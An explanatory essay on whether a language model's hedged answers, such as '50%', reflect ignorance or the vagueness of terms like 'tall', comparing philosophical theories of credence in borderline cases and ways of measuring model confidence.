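# Testing whether a language model's hedging reflects ignorance or indeterminacy

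## Why the same 50% can mean two different things

A large language model generates text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. When asked whether a claim is true, it often hedges with an answer such as "probably", "hard to say" or "about 50%". The same 50% can reflect ignorance, meaning that the model lacks a fact that would settle the claim, or indeterminacy, meaning that the claim has no settled truth value and no further fact would supply one.

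A probability such as 50% expresses what philosophers call a credence, a degree of belief in a claim, from 0 (certainly false) to 1 (certainly true). It is an open question whether language models have credences in the sense that people do. *On the attribution of confidence to large language models* (Keeling and Street, 2024) argues that researchers who attribute credences to models generally mean it literally. It concludes that models plausibly have credences, but that the evidence is inconclusive.

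Take a basketball squad whose players range from 170 to 200 cm, and the claim "this player is tall", meaning tall for this squad. Someone puts the claim to a model in four versions, which differ only in what the model learns about the player's height:

- Case A: the height is 199 cm.
- Case B: the height is either 171 cm or 199 cm, with equal chance.
- Case C: the height is 185 cm.
- Case D: the height is either 199 cm or 185 cm, with equal chance.

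In case A, a sensible credence is close to 1. In case B it is 0.5, because the player is either plainly tall or plainly not, and a tape measure would show which. In case C the player has already been measured and is in the middle of the range, so a model that answers 50% is not missing a measurement. Case D combines ignorance and indeterminacy. Ordinary averaging gives it 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × c, where c is the right credence for case C, which philosophers disagree about. If c is 0.5, the result is 0.75; if c is 0, the result is 0.5, the same as in case B.

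The words "for this squad" fix the comparison class, the group against which someone is judged to be tall. *Vagueness* (Égré, 2026) illustrates "tall" with a smooth curve on which the cut-off is random, centred on 180 cm with a standard deviation of 5 cm. On that curve, a height of 185 cm counts as tall with a probability of about 0.84. So a model that ignores the squad and answers for men in general could lean well towards "tall" in case C without making a mistake about vagueness.

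### Peirce and intrinsic uncertainty

The player in case C is a borderline case, something to which a vague word neither clearly applies nor clearly fails to apply. Égré contrasts "Mary has 11 siblings" with "Mary has many siblings". Counting her siblings settles whether the first sentence is true, but can leave the second just as doubtful as before.

The American philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce described this kind of doubt in a 1902 dictionary entry, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Vagueness*. For Peirce, a claim is vague when it is "intrinsically uncertain" whether the speaker would have taken the claim to allow or exclude some possible state of things. The uncertainty arises "because the speaker's habits of language were indeterminate", not because the interpreter is ignorant. Suppose the squad's coach calls players tall every day. The coach's habits settle that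 a player of 199 cm is tall and that one of 171 cm is not, but they don't settle the case of a player of 185 cm. Even a complete record of everything the coach ever said would not show whether that player counts as tall. Agler argues in *Peirce and the specification of borderline vagueness* that Peirce was the first to distinguish this condition from related ones such as generality and lack of detail.

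Most doubtful cases, unlike Case C, could be settled by some further method. The encyclopedia's example is a mother who cannot tell by looking whether her son is obese. She can calculate his body mass index, and if that leaves her in doubt, she can use a weight-for-height chart. The boy is a borderline case relative to each method that fails to settle the question, but he is an absolute borderline case only if no possible method would settle it. Case C is meant to be absolute, but the two kinds can look alike to someone writing test claims.

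### Three accounts of a borderline claim

Peirce's description presupposes that there is no verdict on 185 cm, which not everyone accepts. The dispute is over bivalence, the principle that every claim is either true or false.

Epistemicists keep bivalence, the principle that every statement is either true or false. They hold that a sharp line, say at 185.4 cm, divides the tall players from the others, and that nobody can find out where it is. Timothy Williamson, the view's best-known defender, compares the line's position to long-term weather because it depends on how very many speakers use the word "tall", in ways too intricate to trace.

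Supervaluationists consider every acceptable way of making "tall" precise, such as over 183 cm or over 186 cm. A claim is true if it is true under all of these cutoffs, false if it is false under all of them, and otherwise neither, which is called a truth-value gap. The claim that the 185 cm player is tall is therefore neither true nor false, but "this player is tall or not tall" is still true because it holds under every cutoff.

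On the degree-of-truth account, a claim can be true to any degree between 0 and 1, and the claim in case C might be 0.5 true. Under the usual rule, a conjunction is only as true as its least true part, so "this player is tall and not tall" would also be 0.5 true. Fuzzy logic is the best-known version of this account. Bennett and Gomez Alvarez (2023) report in *Vagueness in Predicates and Objects* that it dominates among computer scientists, while many philosophers favour some form of supervaluationism.

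Credences and degrees of truth both run from 0 to 1, but they measure different things. Someone could be certain that a claim is half true. A model's "50%" in case C might therefore mean that it is 50% confident the claim is true, or that it is fully confident the claim is half true.

List, Egré and Dietrich (2026), in *Supervaluationism about vagueness and indeterminacy*, prove a result that limits the choice between these accounts. They treat each acceptable way of drawing the line as a complete set of verdicts, and ask which rules could use many such sets to determine what is true overall. They require the rule to work for any verdicts, to follow them when they agree on everything, and to decide each claim only by the verdicts on that claim. If the rule must also respect classical logic and make every claim either true or false and never both, they prove that it can only copy one privileged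 set of verdicts. This is the epistemicist's picture, in which one line is correct even if nobody can tell which. A theorist who wants every acceptable line to count has to drop one of these requirements, and supervaluationists drop bivalence, the requirement that every claim be either true or false.

Sentences without vague words can also threaten bivalence. "This sentence is false" leads to a contradiction whether one calls it true or false. A future contingent is a claim about a future event that present facts and laws leave open, such as "this player will score tomorrow" if nothing yet determines whether the player will. Some philosophers hold that such a claim is neither true nor false today. The claim about the player differs from case C because tomorrow's game will settle it.

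### Why machine learning's two kinds of uncertainty do not fit

Machine learning researchers divide uncertainty into two kinds. Epistemic uncertainty comes from what a model does not know, so more information can reduce it. Aleatoric uncertainty is irreducible because it lies in the subject matter. The survey *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) gives the example of a fair coin, where no extra context or training data would allow a better prediction than 50%. Under this scheme, Case B looks epistemic, and Case C has to be classed as aleatoric, like the coin.

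A borderline case differs from a coin toss, although the uncertainty in both is irreducible. After a thousand tosses, a forecaster who said 50% each time can count the heads and check whether the forecasts were accurate. No later event settles whether a 185 cm player is tall, so the forecaster has no outcomes to count.

*The Origins of Stochasticity* (Ou, Liang and colleagues, 2026) classifies the ambiguity of human language as aleatoric uncertainty, but also calls the two-way division too crude for language models. *Uncertainty Quantification and Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (2025) does both as well. Ou and colleagues propose a finer scheme that sorts uncertainty by where it enters the process: the input, the model's parameters, the word-by-word probabilities, or the procedure that picks the words. This may help an engineer find a fault, but in the squad example it would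 probably put cases B and C together, because incomplete prompts and ambiguous prompts both count as input uncertainty.

The word "epistemic" can also mislead, because philosophers and engineers use it differently. An epistemicist about vagueness says that the uncertainty in case C is a lack of knowledge that nothing can remove. That would make it epistemic in the philosopher's sense but not in the engineer's, which covers only uncertainty that can be reduced.

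The division between epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty is unstable even without vagueness. *Extending Epistemic Uncertainty Beyond Parameters Would Assist in Designing Reliable LLMs* (2025) points out that a coin toss stops being aleatoric for anyone who can learn the coin's full physical state, so the label depends on how the situation is modeled. Kirchhof, Kasneci and Kasneci (2025), in *Position*, find that the definitions in use contradict one another. In their simplest example, which has the same structure as case B, a learner has narrowed the possibilities to two, one where the probability of "yes" is 0 and one where it is 1. The learner's epistemic uncertainty is as high as possible if the term means disagreement among the remaining possibilities, but almost zero if it means the number of possibilities left.

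A more useful way to distinguish the cases is by how new facts would change the credence. In case B, a measurement moves it to nearly 0 or nearly 1, as the toss does for the coin. In case C, we already have every measurement, and the credence stays where it was.

### One unclear boundary or several meanings

Vagueness also differs from ambiguity. A vague word has one meaning with an unclear boundary, while an ambiguous word has several meanings. In *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs*, Gur-Arieh, Wang and Fazelpour (2026) give "tall" as an example of a vague word and "harmful" as an example of an ambiguous one, since harm may be physical, emotional or reputational. They add that a word can be both, because even after a speaker settles on emotional harm, it is unclear where emotional harm begins. The word "big" in "This player is big" is also both. It may mean large or important, and either meaning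 has borderline cases.

List and colleagues retell a nineteenth-century New York court case about the ambiguous word "fish". An inspector of fish oil claimed $75 for inspecting three casks of whale oil. Everyday usage at the time counted sea creatures as fish, but in the scientific sense whales were mammals, and the owner of the casks owed nothing. The court chose the everyday sense and the inspector won. Because the dispute was over which sense applied, further study of whales would not have helped either side.

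Some theorists think vagueness and ambiguity are the same phenomenon. Égré classes vagueness as a form of ambiguity whose precise readings lie very close together, such as "taller than 185 cm" and "taller than 186 cm", whereas the two meanings of "bat" are unrelated. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy separates the two on the grounds that someone who has used an ambiguous word can say which sense they meant and still be speaking literally, but nobody can make "child" literally mean "person under eighteen" just by intending it. Whichever side is right about the theory, the encyclopedia's distinction is more useful for testing models, because a speaker can remove an ambiguity by answering a question about what they meant, but the coach cannot remove the doubt about 185 cm that way.

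### Four ways to get a credence out of a model

All of this assumes that we can measure a model's credence. There are four methods for doing so, called readouts. Keeling and Street describe three at length and treat the fourth as exploratory.

1. Ask for a number: "How confident are you, from 0 to 100, that this player is tall?"
2. Ask "Is this player tall?" a hundred times and count how often the model answers yes.
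3. Ask "True or false?" and read off the probability that the model assigns to "True" as its next word.
4. Train a probe, a small classifier that takes the model's internal activations as input and predicts some property of the claim, usually whether it is true.

Keeling and Street have doubts about each of these ways to measure a model's credence. A stated number is one random draw from several the model could have produced. The count of yes answers depends on the temperature, a setting that sharpens or flattens the model's probabilities. Next-word probabilities apply to words rather than to the claim a credence is about. A probe that predicts truth better than chance does not show that the activations work as a degree of belief.

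The readouts also disagree with one another. Ghosh, Kumar and Garg (2026), in *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models*, compared stated confidence, probes and agreement among repeated answers in five small models of the Qwen2.5 family. Stated confidence had almost no correlation with the other two (0.086). The models' apparent confidence also depended on how they were asked. They gave a confidence of 90 or more in 13,121 of 15,000 responses, but passed on more than a quarter of those same items when a right answer earned one point, a wrong one lost two and a pass scored zero. A single stated "50%" is therefore weak evidence of either ignorance or indeterminacy, though larger models may well be more consistent.

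A model is well calibrated if its credences match how often the claims turn out true, so that about 80% of the claims to which it gives 80% are true. Terranova, Birch and Ross (2026), in *Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs*, compared the calibration of four readouts on multiple-choice questions in seven languages. Next-word probabilities were best calibrated, followed by repeated sampling, then verbal hedges such as "probably", and finally stated numbers. This ranking is useful for choosing a readout in case B, but it does not carry over to case C, because every question in the set had a right answer.

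Asking for more than one number does not obviously help either. In *Breaking the Chains of Probability*, Leyva-Vázquez and Smarandache (2026) argue that probabilities that must sum to 1 blur ignorance together with vagueness and paradox. They had four older OpenAI models rate truth, indeterminacy and falsity on separate scales. Their example of ignorance, "The number of stars in the universe is even", and their paradox, "This sentence is false", both received an average indeterminacy score of 0.865. This is weak evidence, since each statement received twenty answers and "star" has borderline cases, but it gives no sign that the extra scale separates what nobody knows from what has no settled truth value.

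### What each kind of hedge calls for

The distinction matters because the remedies differ. Kirchhof and colleagues recommend that a model look up knowledge it lacks, and that it ask the user what they meant when a question is underspecified. An unclear boundary calls for a stipulation. If the coach needs the tall players for a drill, someone has to set a cut-off, such as "over 188 cm". According to the encyclopedia, this changes the subject, since the claim is now about players over 188 cm rather than tall players. The coach can still use a cut-off, but should announce it.

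Gur-Arieh and colleagues worry about models that classify borderline cases without indicating that they are borderline. In 2023, an Iowa school district that had to remove library books depicting "sex acts" used ChatGPT to screen its catalogue. For a borderline book, a plain yes or no would have hidden the need for a choice about how to apply the term.

The opposite mistake is to call a question indeterminate when it only needs more investigation. According to the encyclopedia, one can find where a snake's tail begins by tracing down from the rib cage, even though the question sounds as if it has no answer. A model that treats case B like case C makes this mistake, and offers to discuss the meaning of "tall" when it should ask for a measurement. Case D also calls for measuring first. If the height is 199 cm, the question is settled. Someone needs to choose a cut-off only if it is 185 cm.

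## Deciding which credence is correct for an indeterminate claim

Scoring a model's answer to case C requires first deciding what a good answer would be. The credence in case B should be 0.5, which nobody disputes. For the 185 cm player, philosophers have defended 0.5, 0, and a choice between 0 and 1, and some deny that there is one correct number. They disagree just as much about combined claims such as "this player is tall and not tall", which often distinguish theories that agree on the simple claim.

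Let p be the claim "this player is tall", said of a player who is 185 cm, and suppose that 185 cm falls exactly in the middle of the borderline heights. An epistemicist is then 50% confident that the unknown cut-off for "tall" is at or below 185 cm. A degree theorist treats p as 0.5 true, and a supervaluationist holds that p is true under half of the acceptable cut-offs.

### Two ways to arrive at 50%

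Epistemicists need no special theory of credence for vague claims. Someone who knows the player's height but not where the sharp line falls should spread credence over the line's possible positions, as a forecaster does over tomorrow's temperatures. In case C, the credence in p is the credence that the line lies at or below 185 cm, which is 0.5. The credence in p in case D is therefore 0.75. The ordinary laws of probability hold, so the credences in p and not-p sum to 1 and "tall and not tall" gets 0.

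The philosopher Hartry Field finds this position "beyond belief". In *Indeterminacy, Degree of Belief, and Excluded Middle* (2000), he argues that physicists distinguish questions that nobody can answer from questions that have no answer. Lorentz and Einstein agreed that nobody could verify whether two distant events were absolutely simultaneous, but they disagreed about whether there was a fact of the matter. Field thinks epistemicists lose this distinction by treating "Is Joe rich?" like a question about the interior of a black hole.

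Nicholas J. J. Smith, who believes in degrees of truth, arrives at the same numbers differently. On Smith's theory, which Keefe (2016) sets out and attacks in *Degrees of belief, expected and actual*, a credence is an expected degree of truth. The believer lists the ways the world might be, multiplies the probability of each by the claim's degree of truth there, and adds up the results:

credence in p = P(w₁) × (truth of p in w₁) + … + P(wₙ) × (truth of p in wₙ)

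In case B this gives 0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.5. In case C there is only one possibility, in which p is 0.5 true, so the credence is again 0.5. Case D gives 0.75.

Smith and the epistemicist assign different credences to combined claims. For Smith, "and" takes the lower of two degrees of truth and "or" takes the higher, so in case C "tall and not tall" and "tall or not tall" both get 0.5. In case D, "tall and not tall" gets 0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. In case B nothing is borderline, so Smith's formula reduces to ordinary probability.

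Many people will be unwilling to give a contradiction any credence. Keefe raises a parallel objection about "or". People readily agree that a patch on the border between red and orange is "red or orange", but on Smith's theory their confidence in that should be no higher than their confidence in "red" or in "orange", whichever is greater.

### Whether vague conjunctions multiply

The main argument that credences in vague claims need not obey the laws of probability comes from Stephen Schiffer. MacFarlane, in *The Things We (Sorta Kinda) Believe*, explains it with two coins. Someone about to toss two fair coins should have a credence of 0.5 that the first will land heads and 0.5 that the second will land tails. Because the tosses are independent, their credence that both will happen should be 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. Suppose instead that the first coin is borderline shiny and the second is borderline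 old, and that someone who has inspected them has a credence of 0.5 in each of "the first is shiny" and "the second is old". It does not seem irrational for them to have a credence of 0.5 in "the first is shiny and the second is old" as well. If this is reasonable, these credences are not ordinary probabilities.

Schiffer concludes that partial belief comes in two kinds. Standard partial belief reflects uncertainty and obeys the laws of probability. Vagueness-related partial belief reflects being pulled toward both a claim and its negation, and it follows the rules of many-valued logic, in which a conjunction gets the lower of its parts' values. A person can have both kinds of belief in one claim. Schiffer's basic law is that the four degrees of belief, standard and vagueness-related, in a claim and in its negation, sum to 1. In case D, for example, the chance that the player is 199 cm gives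 a standard belief of 0.5 in p, and the chance that the player is 185 cm gives vagueness-related beliefs of 0.25 in p and 0.25 in not-p.

Wright (2006), in *Vagueness-related Partial Belief and the Constitution of Borderline Cases*, accepts the point about conjunctions and uses it against epistemicism. In his example, Tom gradually loses hair and gains fat until he is borderline bald and borderline fat. An observer who is 0.6 confident that Tom weighs over 220 pounds, and 0.6 confident that he has fewer than 7,000 hairs, should be only 0.36 confident of both. But an observer who hesitantly accepts "Tom is fat" and "Tom is bald" can accept the conjunction just as hesitantly. Wright argues that if epistemicists were right, all four claims would be about unknown facts, so the observer's confidence in the two vague claims should multiply in the same way.

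An epistemicist has to call the observer's attitude to the vague pair a mistake. This is less of a problem than it sounds, because Wright and MacFarlane appeal only to what seems rational, and people's sense of what is rational can be wrong about probability. A tester can still use the argument to write a concrete question. If a player is borderline tall and, independently, borderline fast, an epistemicist should assign "tall and fast" a credence of 0.25, while Schiffer or Smith should assign it 0.5.

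MacFarlane finds the idea of two kinds of belief compelling but thinks Schiffer's rules fail. Suppose Tek is slightly taller than Tim, both are borderline tall, and someone has a vagueness-related belief of 0.5 that Tek is tall and 0.4 that Tim is. Their belief that Tek is not tall is then also 0.5. Schiffer's rule gives a conjunction the lower value of its two parts, so "Tim is tall and Tek is tall" gets 0.4, but so does "Tim is tall and Tek is not", even though Tek is taller. Smith's theory has the same problem because it uses the same rule for conjunctions.

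Schiffer's rules also conflict with the law that the four numbers sum to 1. MacFarlane describes a believer whose attitudes to "Frank is bald" and "Mary is tall" each obey the law, but whose four numbers for the conjunction sum to 0.97. The gap is larger for two independent players who are both in case D. For "both are tall", the rules give a standard belief of 0.25, no standard belief against, and a vagueness-related belief of 0.25 on each side. These sum to 0.75. Schiffer's worked example assumes some standard belief against each claim, which case D lacks. Averaging over the four possible pairs of heights instead gives a standard belief of 0.25 and a vagueness-related belief of 0.375 on each side, which sum to 1. So the fault is in Schiffer's method of combining beliefs, and the distinction between the two kinds of belief could still be sound.

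Wright raises a separate worry about Schiffer's attempt to define a borderline case by the attitude it produces. A neurological disorder could in principle give someone a vagueness-related belief that it will snow tomorrow, and this would not make the claim about snow vague. If Schiffer replies that the belief must come from the person's grasp of a vague concept, his definition becomes circular, because vagueness then explains the attitude that is supposed to define it. Likewise, answers that fit Schiffer's pattern are some evidence that a language model has recognised a borderline case, but something else could have produced them.

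### Low credence in a claim and in its negation

Field also rejects ordinary probability for vague claims, but keeps classical logic. He starts from a puzzle from the epistemicist Timothy Williamson. In the puzzle, the 185 cm player is either tall or not tall, and whichever is true is determinately true. So there is a determinate fact about whether the player is tall, and by the same reasoning nothing is ever indeterminate.

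Field accepts the first step but denies that p and "determinately p" amount to the same thing. The task is then to explain what "determinately" adds. Field does this by describing an ideal believer. Take an ordinary probability function P, as a device for calculation only, and define the believer's actual credence Q in any claim as the probability that the claim is determinately true:

Q(p) = P(determinately p)

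Let q₊ be the probability that the player is determinately tall, q₋ the probability that the player is determinately not tall, and q₀ the probability of neither. The three sum to 1, so:

Q(p) + Q(not-p) = q₊ + q₋ = 1 − q₀

In case B, q₀ is 0, so the believer follows ordinary probability. In case C, q₀ is 1, so the credence is 0 in both "tall" and "not tall". In case D, q₊ is 0.5, and q₋ is 0 because 171 cm is no longer possible, so the complement sum is 0.5. "Tall or not tall" gets 1 in all three cases, since a truth of logic is determinately true whatever the player's height.

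This also answers Williamson's puzzle. In case C, Field's believer gives credence 1 to "tall or not tall", 0 to the conjunction of the two "if" premises, read in the standard logical way, and 0 to the conclusion that p has a determinate truth value. More generally, the complement sum equals the believer's credence that p has a determinate truth value. On Field's theory, then, a model's credences in "tall" and "not tall" together also measure its credence that the question has a determinate answer.

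A credence of 0 usually means certainty that a claim is false, but Field's believer in case C gives "tall" a credence of 0 without thinking the player is not tall. By giving both answers low credence, the believer expresses the view that speculating about which is right is misguided. The believer may still be unsure whether 185 cm is a clear borderline case or close to the edge of the borderline region. "It is borderline" then gets less than 1, because its credence under Q is only the probability that the player is determinately borderline. If that probability is 0.6, the believer gives 0 to "tall", 0 to "not tall" and 0.6 to "borderline".

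A low complement sum might also come from a cause that has nothing to do with vagueness. Some philosophers represent a poorly informed believer by a set of probability functions. If a believer thinks that the chance of rain is somewhere between 0.2 and 0.8, the lowest values for "rain" and "no rain" sum to only 0.4, although the weather will be one or the other. Field replies that such lowest values break a law that Q obeys:

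Q(A or B) ≥ Q(A) + Q(B) − Q(A and B)

Suppose the believer will also toss a fair coin. Let A be "the coin lands heads", and B be "the coin lands heads if it rains and tails if it doesn't". Both A and B have probability 0.5 whatever the chance of rain. The lowest probability of "A and B" is 0.1, so the lowest probability of "A or B" ought to be at least 0.5 + 0.5 − 0.1 = 0.9, but it is 0.6. If a model's credences in a claim and its negation sum to less than 1, a tester therefore needs to check combined claims, or a matched control without vagueness, before attributing the shortfall to indeterminacy.

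### Extremes without a compromise

Other philosophers think that a classical account of truth and logic rules out a middling credence in case C. One such view is "sincere classicism", which J. Robert G. Williams defends. It agrees with epistemicists that the claim that a 185 cm player is tall is either true or false, but holds that it is indeterminate which, and that this is not a matter of ignorance. One should believe p if p is true and not believe it if p is false, so in case C one should have credence 1 or credence 0, and it is indeterminate which.

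Williams (2011), in *Classicism and Indeterminacy*, discusses a case almost identical to case D, in which a hidden patch is equally likely to be clearly red or borderline red. The credence should be 1 if the borderline shade counts as red and 0.5 if it doesn't. The compromise of 0.75 is wrong either way, and Williams concludes that it is definitely wrong. This contradicts the epistemicist and Smith, who both require 0.75.

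The argument depends on whether an option that is wrong on every possibility must be wrong overall. Under ordinary uncertainty, it need not be. Williams gives a familiar example in which ten miners are all in shaft A or all in shaft B, nobody knows which, and a flood is coming. Blocking the right shaft saves all ten, blocking the wrong one kills them all, and doing nothing kills one. Wherever the miners are, blocking their shaft would be better than doing nothing, but doing nothing is plainly the sensible choice when nobody knows where they are. Williams holds that this defence of hedging fails when the possibilities are different ways of drawing an unsettled line.

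That is a strong claim, and Williams concedes that following the rule would be reckless if the future is indeterminate and the miners have yet to enter a shaft. Williams takes this as a reason against treating the future as indeterminate, but it could equally be a reason to doubt the rule. The rule is easier to accept for "tall", although even there a coach might reasonably want to hedge between two ways of drawing the line.

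*Decision-Making Under Indeterminacy* (Williams 2014) represents the believer's attitude by a set of credences, one for each acceptable way of drawing the line. In case C the set contains 0 and 1, and in case D it contains 0.5 and 1. Williams then asks how someone with such a set should act. Alpha, who cares only about himself, is about to enter a machine from which Omega will emerge, and it will be indeterminate whether Omega is Alpha. Alpha can invest money that only Omega will receive. Investing is worth 100 if he is Omega and −100 if not, while refusing is worth 10 if he is Omega and −90 if not. If the machine gave him an ordinary 50% chance of survival, he should invest, since the expected value is 0 for investing and −40 for refusing. When his survival is indeterminate, there is no such average. Williams proposes that he choose at random, with a chance of investing equal to the share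 of acceptable lines that favour it.

A believer who followed that rule in case C would answer "tall" about half the time, as might someone guessing in case B. Indeterminacy also doesn't always produce a set with more than one number in it. Williams invents the word "hails", which is indeterminate between "heads" and "tails". The correct credence in "This fair coin will land hails" is exactly 0.5 on either meaning, although the claim is indeterminate whichever way the coin lands.

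Dorr (2003), in *Vagueness Without Ignorance*, starts with a conversation about a glass of water. One person can see the glass just well enough to know that it is between 60% and 70% full. If a friend who can't see it asks "Is it at least 65% full?", the right reply is "I don't know". If the friend asks "Is it pretty full?", "I don't know" would be misleading, because it suggests that the speaker can't see the glass very well. "Yes" and "no" would also mislead, by making the friend expect more or less water than there is. A cooperative speaker says "sort of" or "about two-thirds". The first question corresponds to case B and the second to case C.

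Dorr thinks the speaker's reluctance to answer "yes" or "no" to the second question has nothing to do with ignorance. He assigns no credence to the borderline claim and holds that it is indeterminate whether the speaker knows, or even believes, that the glass is pretty full. If asked "Do you think it's pretty full?", Dorr would be inclined to hedge again by saying "I do and I don't".

Dorr also accepts that "the glass is pretty full or it isn't" is determinately true, and explains that people resist saying it because it invites the question "Which?", to which they have no straightforward answer. A speaker who really is ignorant doesn't resist, because "I don't know" is then a good answer. A model might therefore refuse to affirm "tall or not tall" in case C for conversational reasons, even though it accepts that the sentence is true.

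### What each theory predicts

The table shows what the theories that assign numbers predict for the three cases. It assumes that 185 cm is a clear borderline case. In the epistemicist's rows, "borderline" means that nobody can know which side of the line the player is on. For Schiffer, the number before the slash is standard belief and the number after it is vagueness-related belief, and the numbers for combined claims are averages over the possible heights. For Williams, the first number applies if 185 cm counts as tall and the second if it does not.

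| Theory | Case | p | not-p | p or not-p | p and not-p | it is borderline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epistemicist | B | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| | C | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| | D | 0.75 | 0.25 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Field | B | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| | C | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| | D | 0.5 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Smith | B | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| | C | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| | D | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
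| Schiffer | B | 0.5 / 0 | 0.5 / 0 | 1 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 |
| | C | 0 / 0.5 | 0 / 0.5 | 0 / 0.5 | 0 / 0.5 | 1 / 0 |
| | D | 0.5 / 0.25 | 0 / 0.25 | 0.5 / 0.25 | 0 / 0.25 | 0.5 / 0 |
| Williams | B | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| | C | 1 or 0 | 0 or 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| | D | 1 or 0.5 | 0 or 0.5 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |

Epistemicists and Smith give p the same credence in case B as in case C. If either is right, a perfectly rational model answers "50%" to both, so that number alone could not show whether the model's hedging reflects ignorance or indeterminacy. An epistemicist's answers differ between the two cases only in the last column. Smith's also differ for "tall or not tall" and "tall and not tall". Field's believer gives p different credences in B and C, but gives it 0.5 in both B and D. The believer's answers in B and D differ only in the credence in "not tall" and on the combined question about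 borderline status.

The theories agree about case B and the last column, so a model that calls the 199 cm player borderline, or gives "tall" and "not tall" a credence of 0.8 each in case B, is wrong on every theory. In case C, a credence of 0.5 in "tall and not tall" is wrong on Field's theory but correct on Smith's.

Choosing a height away from the middle of the borderline region also helps. Suppose the player is 187 cm, an epistemicist is 80% confident that the cutoff for "tall" is 187 cm or lower, and Smith counts "tall" as 0.8 true. Both give "tall" a credence of 0.8, but Smith gives "tall and not tall" 0.2, while the epistemicist gives it 0. Field still gives 0 to both "tall" and "not tall", as long as 187 cm is a clear borderline case.

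### A proof that pushes the credence to zero

Field's zeros look extreme, and most philosophers would prefer something in the middle. Santorio and Williams, in *Indeterminacy and Triviality*, prove that the middle is harder to defend than it looks. They start from four principles about rational belief:

- Certainty: anyone who is certain of p must be certain that p is determinately true.
- Identity: someone who has just learned p has credence 1 in p.
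- Bound: if learning p would make someone certain of q, their credence in q is already at least as high as their credence in p.
- Closure: a rational believer who gives p some credence, and then learns p, is still rational.

Santorio and Williams use bets to motivate Certainty, the principle that concerns indeterminacy. Someone who is certain that a player is tall should accept a bet on it at almost any odds, and it would be strange to accept such a bet while doubting that the player is determinately tall.

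Case D shows how the proof works. Suppose a coach has a credence of 0.75 that the player is tall and 0.5 that the player is determinately tall, which is the chance that the player's height is 199 cm. The coach then learns only that the player is tall.

1. By Identity, the coach's credence in "tall" becomes 1.
2. By Closure, the coach is still rational, so Certainty still applies.
3. By Certainty, the coach's credence in "determinately tall" is also 1.
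4. By Bound, the earlier credence in "determinately tall" must have been at least as high as the earlier credence in "tall".

But 0.5 is less than 0.75, so the coach was not rational to begin with. In general, a credence in p can never exceed the credence that p is determinately true. In case C, the coach is certain that the player is not determinately tall, so the credence in "tall" has to be 0. The same reasoning gives 0 for "not tall". Santorio and Williams call this conclusion rejectionism.

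The proof is valid, so anyone who wants a credence above 0 in case C has to give up one of the four principles. Field can accept the conclusion, since on Field's theory the credences in p and in "determinately p" are always equal. Epistemicists can accept it too, but it has no effect for them because they think every claim has a settled truth value, and so they are never certain that p is neither determinately true nor determinately false.

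Smith has a harder choice. Smith's believer is certain of p only if p is wholly true in every remaining possibility, so Certainty holds, and the weak point must be what happens when someone learns a vague claim. The standard formula calculates a new credence by dividing the old credence in both claims together by the old credence in the claim learned. After learning that the player is tall, the coach's credence in "determinately tall" would be 0.5 ÷ 0.75, or about 0.67, while the credence in "tall" would be 1. On Smith's theory, no rational believer could have both credences. Smith must therefore say either that nobody can learn a vague claim by itself, which abandons Closure, or that the standard formula is wrong for vague claims, which is the usual way to abandon Bound.

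Santorio and Williams consider both replies without settling on either. Restricting learning to determinate claims is awkward because so much everyday information is vague. When a scout phones a coach to say "she's tall", the coach seems to learn something. A defender of the restriction could say that the coach actually learns that the scout called her tall, which changes the probabilities of her possible heights.

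Giving up Certainty is the natural choice for a sincere classicist. Someone who treats 185 cm as tall has credence 1 in case D but gives "determinately tall" only 0.5, and will have to explain the strange bets.

Weakening Certainty does not help much. Someone looking along a row of roses that shade from red to orange might be certain that one is red but only nearly certain that it is determinately red. Santorio and Williams show that if this drop in confidence must be small, the credence in a known borderline claim still has to be close to 0. They get a similar result for believers who are never certain of anything. They also replace "determinately" with a weaker condition, such as being true under three-quarters of the acceptable cut-offs. For a player in the very middle of the borderline region, neither the claim nor its negation meets that condition, so the claim still gets a credence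 of 0.

They nevertheless doubt that a credence of 0 is right for every kind of indeterminacy. Someone who thinks it is not yet settled whether they will catch a train this afternoon is normally uncertain about it and does not reject the idea. The proof shows that a middling credence in case C has a disadvantage, but not that it is irrational.

It also suggests asking a model in case D how likely the player is to be 199 cm if someone says only that the player is tall. An epistemicist should answer about 67%, because the 185 cm player might also be on the tall side of the line. Field's rule for conditional credence gives 100%, because only the 199 cm player is determinately tall.

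### One kind of credence or two

Smith's theory and Schiffer's agree on much of the arithmetic, but Smith insists that there is only one kind of credence. Smith takes a credence in p to be the strength of a person's tendency to act as if p were true, and thinks a person can have only one such strength at a time. Someone's reaction to a barking dog may depend both on the dog being only borderline dangerous and on how little they know about it, but they cannot back away slowly and run away screaming at the same time. Smith concludes that everything that affects the decision must combine into a single overall credence.

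Keefe replies that a single action does not require a single tendency behind it. A person who wants coffee might have no inclination to drink something on the border between coffee and tea, even if it is closer to coffee. Another person might accept drinks near the coffee end but quickly lose interest in those closer to the middle. Both are reasonable, and neither person's inclination to drink increases in proportion to the degree to which the drink is coffee. One could redescribe the first person as wanting something that is definitely coffee, but Keefe doubts that this works for every pattern of inclination.

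Betting causes a further problem. Smith says that one should not make an ordinary bet on a borderline claim, because nobody can settle it. So a credence of 0.5 in case B makes an even-money bet on "tall" fair, but someone with the same credence in case C should not bet. Keefe argues that the single number is therefore little use for guiding action unless one also knows where it came from.

Keefe's most damaging objection concerns people who know all the facts and still disagree. Bob applies the word "tall" a little more freely than Cam, so he is more inclined to call a borderline man tall even when both know the man's exact height. It is natural to say that Bob has a higher credence. But Smith's formula multiplies probabilities by the claim's actual degree of truth, which is the same for everyone, so it assigns Bob and Cam the same credence. Smith could instead use the degree of truth that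 each person judges the claim to have. The formula would then describe Bob and Cam correctly, but it would give a tester less basis for scoring answers. If one model answered 0.4 for the 185 cm player and another answered 0.6, the formula alone would not show that either was wrong.

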